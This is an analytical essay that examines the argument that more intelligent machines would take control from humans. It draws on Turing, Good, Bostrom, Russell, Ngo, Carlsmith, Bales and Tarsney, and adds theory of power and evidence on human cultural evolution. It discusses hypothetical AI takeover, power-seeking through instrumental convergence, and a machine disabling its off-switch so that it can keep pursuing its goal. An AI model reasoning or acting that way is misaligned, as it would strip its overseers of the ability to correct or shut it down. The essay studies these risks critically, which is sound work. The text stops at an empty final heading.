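# Does Control Pass to the Most Capable Agent? Intelligence, Power and the Risks of Human-Level AI

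## The argument that the most intelligent species controls the future

The survival of gorillas depends largely on human goodwill (Gleiser, 2014), since some people hunt them illegally and others work to preserve them. Gorillas have no comparable influence over people, although they are much stronger. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply this explanation to machines. They argue that if people build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines will have roughly the power over people that people now have over gorillas, and humans will lose control of their own future.

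The argument is popular partly because it is short. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger of AI, though he also calls it "very far from airtight logic", in a passage that the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future). Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

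1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because of their intelligence.
3. What held between species will hold between humans and machines.
4. Machines will become more capable than humans.
5. The machines' goals will differ from human goals.

Therefore, humans will lose control to machines.

The claims about humans and animals concern the past and present, and biologists and historians can test them. The claims about machines are forecasts.

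### What the words mean

The argument needs "intelligence" to mean the mental ability to understand, plan and solve problems across many kinds of task. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word similarly, for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses it more broadly, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. If intelligence is simply success in achieving objectives, the premise that humans dominate because of their intelligence is nearly true by definition, since any species that achieves its objectives counts as intelligent. Under the narrower meaning, the premise is a factual claim that could be false.

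An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Its capability is what it can get done with its intelligence, knowledge, tools and speed. A surgeon is more capable in an operating theatre than on a desert island, but equally intelligent in both. People who make this argument conflate intelligence with capability when they explain human dominance by intelligence and then predict that machines will be more capable. They therefore assume that intelligence in machines will turn into capability, as it did in humans over a long history of accumulated technology.

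Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the mental work a skilled person can do, without greatly exceeding the best people overall. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports surveys that use a somewhat lower threshold, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

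### From Turing to the "second species"

The comparison with animals is older than the electronic computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Russell discusses, a party that wants to ban machinery warns that people will end up as far below their machines as "the beasts of the field" are below people.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had Butler in mind when he gave his lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (Turing, 1951) to the '51 Society in Manchester. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded. Turing moves straight from the premise that machines will become more capable than humans to the conclusion that they will take control. He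 doesn't explain why they would want control or how greater intellect would bring it. In a BBC radio talk the same year, he was less definite. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, though even then humans as a species should feel "greatly humbled".

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that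 people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage often drop the proviso, as Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and this changes its meaning a good deal. Good thought that the outcome depended on how the machine was disposed towards people as well as on its superior intellect. He had been plainer six years earlier in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), where he left open whether the explosion would lead to a utopia or to human extermination, and said that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He thus treated the difference in goals as something that designers might prevent. The 1965 paper began by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine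 early. By 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. None of the five premises includes this rivalry among humans.

Bostrom added gorillas to the argument in a passage that appears on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, he writes, but humans have cleverer brains. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humans would come to depend on a superintelligence if one arrived. The passage combines the claims about animals, their explanation by intelligence and the extension to machines. In the book's first chapter, Bostrom also sketches how intelligence led to human dominance. Fairly minor changes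 in the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations, and these abilities led to productive technology and larger populations.

Bostrom concludes only that humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence, not that humanity would be ruined. A gorilla in a well-guarded reserve depends on human decisions as much as one hunted by poachers. Whether humans fared well or badly would depend on what the superintelligence was trying to do. Oxford University Press, the book's publisher, likewise describes humanity's survival as depending on the machine's goals. Bostrom also says that humans have an advantage the gorillas never had, because they "get to make the first move".

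Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem". About ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains substantially more intelligent machines. If unease about smarter machines were all one had to go on, he adds, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research, which he thinks neither likely nor attractive. So he looks for a more specific reason why better AI might turn out badly, and he finds it in the objectives people give to machines. In a later talk, Russell (2024), *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he summarized the part about ability, which he attributed to Turing: human power over the world comes from intelligence, so more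 intelligent systems will be more powerful, and people could not hold power over them forever.

The most careful of these statements comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He calls the reasoning the "second species" argument, because artificial general intelligence (AGI) might leave humanity as only the second most powerful species on Earth. He defends a version with four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and, as a result, the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He thinks each claim has a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

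Ngo improves on the simple argument in two places. He predicts that AIs will surpass humans at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", which gives a reason to extend the argument from species to machines, where Bostrom's passage offers only an analogy. He also makes explicit the fifth premise's assumption that the machines will be goal-directed agents. A machine's goals can differ from human goals only if the machine has goals, and the difference matters to humanity at large only if the machine pursues them on a large scale. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks his confidence in each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident in the arrival of superintelligence, then in the loss of control, then in the conflict of goals, and least confident that the machines will be goal-directed agents.

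The step from species to machines has drawn the sharpest criticism. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so intelligence may not be the whole explanation. He gives more weight to the fact that humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. This difference substantially weakens the analogy as a prediction, but it leaves open whether designers' control will be good enough, which depends mostly on what the machines end up pursuing.

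### Could they, and would they want to?

The argument claims that machines could take control even if people resisted, and that they would try to, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Everything in the argument about animals, intelligence and capability supports the first claim. Only the premise about differing goals supports the second, and the comparison with gorillas is least informative about that premise.

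Either claim can be true without the other. A very able machine might do just what its owners ask, and a machine that seeks power might be too weak to get it. Human history is a poor guide because humans had the ability and the motive together. Ngo remarks that human success came not only from intelligence but also from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Sceptics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, both of whom Russell quotes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, hold that machines will have no urge to dominate or to preserve themselves unless people build it in.

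The main reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Russell's example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off-switch, even without a fear of death. Money, information and influence are likewise useful for many objectives. Carlsmith states the idea more carefully, as a hypothesis about agents that plan strategically and understand how power would help them. The strength of the incentive also depends on the goal. A machine whose goal is to fetch one cup of coffee gains almost nothing from controlling a government, while one with a vast and lasting objective might gain a great deal, which is why Ngo's version specifies large-scale goals.

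Instrumental convergence explains why a machine might seek power, but this would be much less worrying if the machine used that power to do what its designers want. The claim about motive therefore also depends on misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. People leave things out when they state an objective, and a machine that optimises the stated part may push the omitted part to an extreme. For example, a car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would drive at 180 miles per hour. Russell thinks greater intelligence would not correct the error, since nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. His examples assume a machine with a fixed objective, and in his 2024 talk he accepted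 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not have one. He thinks they are worse because developers train them to imitate people, so they may acquire human goals and pursue them on their own behalf. He cites chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, but this is weak evidence because a model can reproduce a human plea without having the goal behind it.

Someone can take all these steps seriously and still be far from certain of the conclusion. Carlsmith divided his own argument into six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to an existential catastrophe, and estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all six would be true by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

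### Systems no more intelligent than people

Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion, rather than superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that on the present course people will lose control to AGI before superintelligence arrives. He writes that people will "lose (or cede)" control, which allows for a voluntary transfer that has no parallel in the history of the gorillas.

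Older writers had less reason to treat human-level AI separately, because they expected AI to stay at that level only briefly. Good estimated that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much. Bostrom compared progress in AI to a train that would probably rush through "Humanville Station" without stopping. The experts in the surveys he reports were less sure. Their combined estimates gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years, so people might live with human-level systems for decades.

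The argument from species fails as it stands for human-level AI, because these machines are by assumption no more intelligent than people, so there is no gap like the one between humans and gorillas. The claim about motive still mostly holds, because a machine with human-level intelligence could work out that it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off, and its designers could misstate its objective just as easily. The claim about ability would need new support from advantages other than superior intellect, such as the number of copies that can run at once, their speed, or the positions that people give them. Turing's lecture mentioned that machines would not die and could learn from one another, which would be advantages at any level of intelligence.

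## What it means to control outcomes

A party controls an outcome to the degree that the outcome depends on what the party wants. When a town council wants a bridge and one is built, the council controlled that outcome if the bridge would not have been built had the council not wanted it. A party can have a lot of control over one outcome and none over another.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, works out a similar idea in defence of the economist Amartya Sen. Someone has a "decisive" preference between A and B if they get A when they prefer A and B when they prefer B. A prisoner who comes to like prison gets what he wants, but his preference is not decisive because he would have stayed there anyway. A preference can be decisive even when someone else makes the choice. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they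 know the patient would refuse it, even though they think it would improve the chance of recovery.

### Causing, benefiting and predicting

Something can cause an outcome without controlling it. Lightning that burns down a barn causes the fire, but it has no goals. People also cause many things they don't control. The drivers in a traffic jam cause it together, though none of them wants it.

It is easy to confuse benefiting from an outcome with controlling it. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses the political philosopher Brian Barry's account of the difference. Barry calls the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you try "decisiveness". A town with a 70 per cent chance of getting a railway station, which lobbying would raise to 75 per cent, is very lucky but barely decisive. For Barry, power is the amount of opposition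 an actor can overcome. If Mexico's interests happened to be closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's were, Mexico would be luckier but no more powerful.

Lukes and Haglund object to a later use of this idea by the political scientist Keith Dowding, who called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments look after business without business having to act. They reply that politicians do this partly because their chances of re-election depend on how businesses behave. Much of the dispute is about whether ministers would have changed their policies if businesses had wanted something else. If they would have, businesses had control even without acting; otherwise, businesses were merely lucky.

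Control also differs from prediction. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. They point out that anyone can predict the sunrise but nobody controls it. Control is also possible without prediction, since the developers of a chess program usually cannot predict its moves but can decide whether it plays. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) conflates the two when it defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to "predict or steer" a system's behaviour.

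Many official definitions of loss of control concern control over the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes it as humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Chin and colleagues think that people care more about outcomes such as a reliable food supply, and that they can lose control over these without any machine gaining it. If litigants swamp the courts with fake evidence made by AI, judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, but no AI system decides the verdicts instead. The claim that humans will lose control to machines therefore combines two claims that need separate support, that humans will lose control and that machines will have it.

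### A thermostat, a pilot and a parent

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on and off. It plays a large part in causing the result, but the resident controls the temperature through it, because the resident chose 20 degrees and would have got 18 by choosing 18. Carlsmith also excludes thermostats from the agents he worries about, because they do not plan with a model of the world. If the resident locks the dial behind a panel that nobody can open and then moves away, the room stays at 20 degrees whatever anyone now wants. A machine can therefore keep producing an outcome that nobody controls any more.

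When passengers charter a plane to Lisbon, the pilot knows how to fly and they do not. But if they had asked for Oslo, the plane would be going to Oslo. The pilot is the most capable party on board and controls the altitude and the angle of descent, but the passengers control the destination, which is the outcome they care about most.

But the pilot could divert the plane, and the passengers could do little about it in the air. Pettit allows that people's preferences may be in control when others follow them under threat of dismissal, and pilots answer to employers, licensing authorities and courts. Without such pressures, the passengers would depend on the pilot's goodwill.

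A child's control over its life depends largely on its parents' goodwill. A parent who picks the school that suits a child best benefits the child but gives it no control. A parent who lets the child pick gives it some control, since a different wish would have led to a different school. Pettit would not call this freedom, because the child's preference is "favour-dependent", meaning it is decisive only as long as the parent permits it. Similarly, if AI systems did whatever people asked but could stop at any time, people would control outcomes in the simple sense, but their control would be only as secure as the systems' goodwill.

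Parents also influence what children want, which the simple definition leaves out. If a parent talks a child into preferring the nearer school and then lets it choose, the outcome depends on the child's wish, which in turn depends on the parent. Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful groups can similarly lead people to hold beliefs that serve those groups. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. In talking it over with an assistant, the person might come under unnoticed pressure to put economic needs above the environment, or the reverse. Someone who can shape another person's wishes shares control over the outcomes that depend on those wishes.

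### Power-to and power-over

Power-to is the ability to achieve things, and power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. A hermit with a good farm may have plenty of power-to but no power-over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses this distinction to separate three things humans might suffer if AI systems seized power.

*Domination* means that someone holds illegitimate power over you. Power-over can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Bales leaves the exact test of legitimacy open, though he thinks it matters whether the holder can use the power against the interests of the people under it. On some views, including Pettit's, merely having such power is enough for domination. Bales thinks that sufficiently capable and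 numerous AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense, so he concentrates on whether they would actually exercise the power.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to make good lives for themselves, for instance by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales applies disenfranchisement to the species as a whole, so humanity under one human dictator is not disenfranchised, although hardly anyone has a say. For most of the dictator's subjects, transferring that authority to a machine might change very little.

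Each of these can happen without the others. Machines that ignored people but poisoned the rivers could incapacitate humanity without giving any orders. Bales also imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation across the galaxy. People could live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation did. He accepts that some would not call this disempowerment. Humans do not control the rest of the galaxy now, so they would be losing the chance to control it more than something they already had.

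### Does power gained by AI have to come from humans?

A simple argument is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and AI systems will gain power, so humans will probably lose it. Bales objects that this argument uses "power" in two senses. One party's gain is another's loss when power means domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to gain power is instrumental convergence, which concerns power-to. Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money or technology. More than one party can gain this kind of power at once. When a researcher gets rich by curing a cancer, for example, both the researcher and the cured patients gain it.

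*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) gives an everyday example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer, so each of them has complete power over the pizza at the same time. This is no longer possible once they want different toppings and refuse to give way. How much one party's power comes at the expense of another's therefore depends on how much their goals conflict, as well as on how much power each has.

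Bales tries to fill the gap in the argument by suggesting that AI systems might use their power-to in order to gain power over people, either to put them to work or to stop them from interfering. This repair works best if the machines are strong enough to overpower people but can still benefit from them or be threatened by them, and if force serves the machines better than trade. Even then, the machines might simply employ people and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. Ordinary life would suffer more under machines with unlimited goals. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has reason to extract all the work it can from people and to treat even small interference as a threat, unlike one whose goal is only to give good advice on a single trade within the next minute.

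The other repair relies on competition for limited resources. Two parties cannot both use the same land, even though a new mining technique may leave everyone with more metal, and taking an existing factory may be easier for a machine than building one. Machines with unlimited goals might take so much that people could no longer support themselves. In the extreme version of this worry, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI could use even the atoms in human bodies for something else. Bales thinks that this depends on disputable assumptions, including goals of extraordinary scope. Enough machines with modest goals could also exhaust what people need.

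Competition for resources is the more robust way to repair the argument, because it doesn't require the machines to have goals involving people or even to notice them. But the argument then rests on a forecast about goals and scarcity instead of a rule about power. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if machines are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, and notably weaker otherwise. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

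### When one position gives more power than another

Carlsmith's definition suggests that an agent could compare its options and pick the one that gives it the most power. Tarsney examines when such a comparison is possible. He imagines an agent choosing between options that each lead, through further choices and chance events, to one of a fixed set of outcomes. Every plan the agent could follow gives each outcome some probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery, and he treats an agent's power in a given position as the range of lotteries it can choose from. This is close to control as dependence on wishes, since a wider range would let the result vary more with what the agent wanted.

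L(s) is the set of lotteries available in position s. In the simplest case, position s gives more power than position t if L(s) contains everything in L(t) and more. A traveller with a bus ticket who is also given a rail pass gains power in this way. Tarsney then asks what an observer should expect an agent to choose, knowing only that it has goals and pursues them by maximising expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. He proves that such an agent is more likely to choose s than t. The choice is not certain, because the bus may already go where the agent wants. If s extends the range of t in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will almost certainly choose s.

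Real options rarely allow such a simple comparison, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares positions by the size of their ranges, regardless of which outcomes they contain. By this measure, someone who can go to any of three cities has more power than someone who can go to either of two others. This method covers more cases, though not all of them.

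Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. An agent in the second position can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first, where it can rule that outcome out, because in the second it would still face a 1/6 chance of it. Neither position has more power in a sense that lets us predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no ranking of all positions by power lets us predict such choices.

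Absolute power is an important exception, because an agent that had it could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no other position could offer it more. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and most agents would make some sacrifice or take some risk to get it. Tarsney's results are therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of machines with a good chance of near-absolute power than of machines in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope to get close to absolute power.

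A single number can measure power if we decide in advance which goals to count. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures a person's power as roughly the number of goals they can freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they can think and how others behave. Tarsney's proof implies that no such number will reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. The paper's measure is instead meant to give machines a quantity of human power to protect and increase.

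A machine that seeks power may not seek the kind that people are afraid of losing. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Ben Levinstein and Bruce Rushing (2023) distinguish being well placed to reach one's own goal, whatever happens, from "resource control", the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. The President of the United States has enormous resource control, but the office would hinder someone who wanted to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing expect any capable machine with a distant goal to make itself well placed to reach it, but whether it seizes resources to do so depends on the goal and on what else the machine can do. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi might take over the chip factories, or it might prefer a thriving economy that keeps inventing better chips. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance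 that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 per cent.

### Unequal votes and equal power

Control over resources is not the same as control over outcomes, as a small voting problem makes clear. Three shareholders, A, B and C, hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. These are the groups that can pass one:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot win without |
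|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| B and C | 51 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given voter and divides by the sum of these counts for all voters. A, B and C each have a count of two out of a total of six, so each has an index of 1/3. C holds 2 per cent of the votes but has as much power as A or B, because any two shareholders can pass a motion and none can do it alone.

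If C sells one vote to A, the holdings become 50, 49 and 1, a well-known case that appears in Wolfram's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*. B and C together then have only 50 votes and lose. A is critical in all three remaining winning coalitions, while B and C are critical in one each. A's index therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's one. Even a large holding can carry no power. If four shareholders have 26, 26, 26 and 22 votes and the quota is again 51, the holder of 22 never makes a difference.

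The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which they rarely are. If A and B always agreed, C would never decide anything. If C always agreed with them too, C would be lucky in Barry's sense but have no control. C's power also depends on everyone obeying the 51-vote rule. So if AI systems came to hold nearly all the world's wealth, people's share of control would still depend on whether the systems acted together and whether they respected rules that gave people a say.

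### When intelligence means getting your way

The most intelligent agent can also lack control, but the broad definition of intelligence, as success at reaching goals, rules this out. When two parties want incompatible things, the one that gets its way counts as more intelligent. A mob that burns down an academy of sciences would count as more intelligent than the scientists. Under this definition, facts about humans and gorillas can't count for or against the claim that the most intelligent agent gains control.

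The circularity becomes a problem when someone changes the definition of intelligence partway through the argument. A machine that outscores people on every examination is more intelligent in the ordinary sense of being better at mental work. But calling it more intelligent in the sense of being more successful assumes that it would prevail over people, which the argument was meant to prove. Carlsmith avoids this by stating that his narrower meaning does not cover "achieving objectives". Levinstein and Rushing use one premise that people can build machines smarter than humans, and another that such machines would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.

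The same mistake is possible when defining power. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's warning that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, it is a tautology that power is worth having. Tarsney's measures avoid this because they do not refer to an agent's particular ends.

Someone could defend the broad definition of intelligence by saying that it measures how well an agent chooses among the actions open to it, not whether it wins. A chess master who starts without a queen may find the best move every time and still lose to a weaker player. This defense removes the circularity, but then greater intelligence no longer guarantees control, because the outcome also depends on the resources each agent starts with.

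## Why humans came to dominate other animals

The forecast about machines relies on the claim that humans control the fate of other species because of their intelligence. Many anthropologists doubt that intelligence, in the sense of individual mental ability, explains much of this control. They give more weight to knowledge accumulated over generations, cooperation among strangers, or population size. If they are right, a machine could surpass any one person in mental ability and still lack whatever made humans dominant.

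Human dominance is also less complete than the comparison with gorillas suggests. The number of cattle depends on how much beef and milk people want, but rats and mosquitoes thrive despite long campaigns to get rid of them. Humans have also destroyed species without meaning to. Prehistoric people probably drove many large animals to extinction whenever they first entered a region, according to Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010), though it's unlikely any hunter planned this. These people lived in small bands and had no metal, writing or cities, so a good explanation of human dominance has to cover them as well as modern industrial societies.

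### Reasoning faster than other species can evolve

Pinker builds on an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved ways to protect itself. Prey animals run, hide or grow armour, and plants make poisons. The animals that eat them evolve countermeasures, which lead to better defences, and each round takes many generations. Humans can invent a new trap, or a way to remove the poison from a root, within a lifetime or even an afternoon, while the plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving. Pinker calls this way of life, which combines cause-and-effect reasoning with cooperation, the "cognitive niche".

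His example is how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn crust from old termite nests there, because it gives off thick smoke, and then seal the other entrances where smoke comes out. They put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after several holes had yielded nothing, a hunter knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for where the burrow ran, dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

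Pinker acknowledges that only some of this was improvised. He thinks know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the others more useful. Someone who tells a friend how to find armadillos can get a favour in return and still knows how to find them. He also cites figures showing that male hunter-gatherers eat more food than they produce until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. If hunting depended mostly on quick thinking, teenagers ought to do better than this. So both sides of the debate agree that hunters need a great deal of knowledge, but they disagree about how much of it people work out by reasoning and how much they copy without knowing why it works.

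### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that no human is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage it through cumulative culture, in which each generation learns knowledge and techniques from the last and improves them.

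They ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because there were no trees, and they built snow houses with low entrance tunnels that kept the heat in. They caught seals by waiting, sometimes for hours, over breathing holes in the ice. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows, so they made them short and lashed sinew along the backs to stop them from breaking.

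In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for this region with two well-equipped ships and three years' supply of food. The ice trapped them near the island, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and his whole crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because the tinned food may have given Franklin's men lead poisoning, and they had to feed a much larger party than the small groups in which the Inuit lived. Still, Franklin's men were intelligent and had every reason to learn, yet in two years of trying they did not develop the skills that Amundsen learned from the Inuit.

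The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they lost skills their own people once had. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these things but could not make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. The survivors were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents and had a strong incentive to reinvent the kayak, but they did not manage to.

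Boyd and colleagues use a simple evolutionary model to show that copying alone does not explain human success. Suppose that some members of a population learn by trial and error, which takes time and effort, and others copy whomever they meet. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy learners, so they get the same information with less effort and leave more offspring. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy each other, and more of what they pick up is out of date because the environment has changed. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than learners, at which point the population is no better adapted than one in which nobody copies. This result contradicts the assumption, made by supporters of the cognitive niche, that sharing a discovery makes everyone better off by spreading the effort of making it.

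Culture helps a population only if it improves what people know. People can improve it by trusting their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copying others when it isn't. Small changes can also add up, since it is much easier to improve a good bow than to design one from nothing. A hunter might copy the shape of one successful neighbour's bow and the sinew lashing of another's, and end up with a better bow than either neighbour's without having invented anything.

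Luck helps too. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it did not work very well. Younger hunters copied him, but their crude versions embarrassed them, so they hid the plates below the waterline. There the plates turned out to steady the kayak enough for shooting, and over the next fifty years other hunters refined them into the modern keel.

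### Toddlers, apes and a puzzle box

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes, included tracking a reward as the cups hiding it switched places and using a stick to reach a reward. The social tasks included learning a solution by watching someone else, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

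| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks correct | about 74% | about 33–36% | about 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and children were better at judging causes before they acted. The children did far better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans are born with special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children learn the rest of what adults can do.

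The children may have had an advantage on the social tasks because the experimenter was human, although the apes had grown up around people. The study also doesn't show how much of the gap in adult reasoning comes from culture and how much from brain development after age two. But its results are evidence against the idea that humans are like chimpanzees with more of every mental ability.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), studied how groups build on a solution. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a box with three stages that had to be completed in order. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

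After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and after 53 hours no capuchin had. Of 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied each other's actions and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. The researchers never saw a chimpanzee or a capuchin give food away voluntarily. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others or received instruction or gifts. The researchers also tested whether stealing, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with a small reward held the animals back, and found no sign that any of these did.

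The psychologist Robert Kurzban praised the work but warned in Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* that its findings were mainly correlations. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) supplied a missing comparison in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* by giving the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each.

| Highest stage reached | In groups (Dean and colleagues) | Alone (Reindl and colleagues) |
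|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 19 |
| Stage 1 or 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Stage 3 | 15 | 9 |

Nine children solved the whole box without anyone to copy, so teaching and imitation were not necessary. The difference in how many reached the last stage could be due to chance. Company mostly helped children get started, perhaps by making them keener to try. The box experiment therefore shows that children learn together in a way that chimpanzees and capuchins don't, but it can't show that culture takes children beyond what they could discover alone, which is the subject of the Arctic examples.

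### Do other animals accumulate culture?

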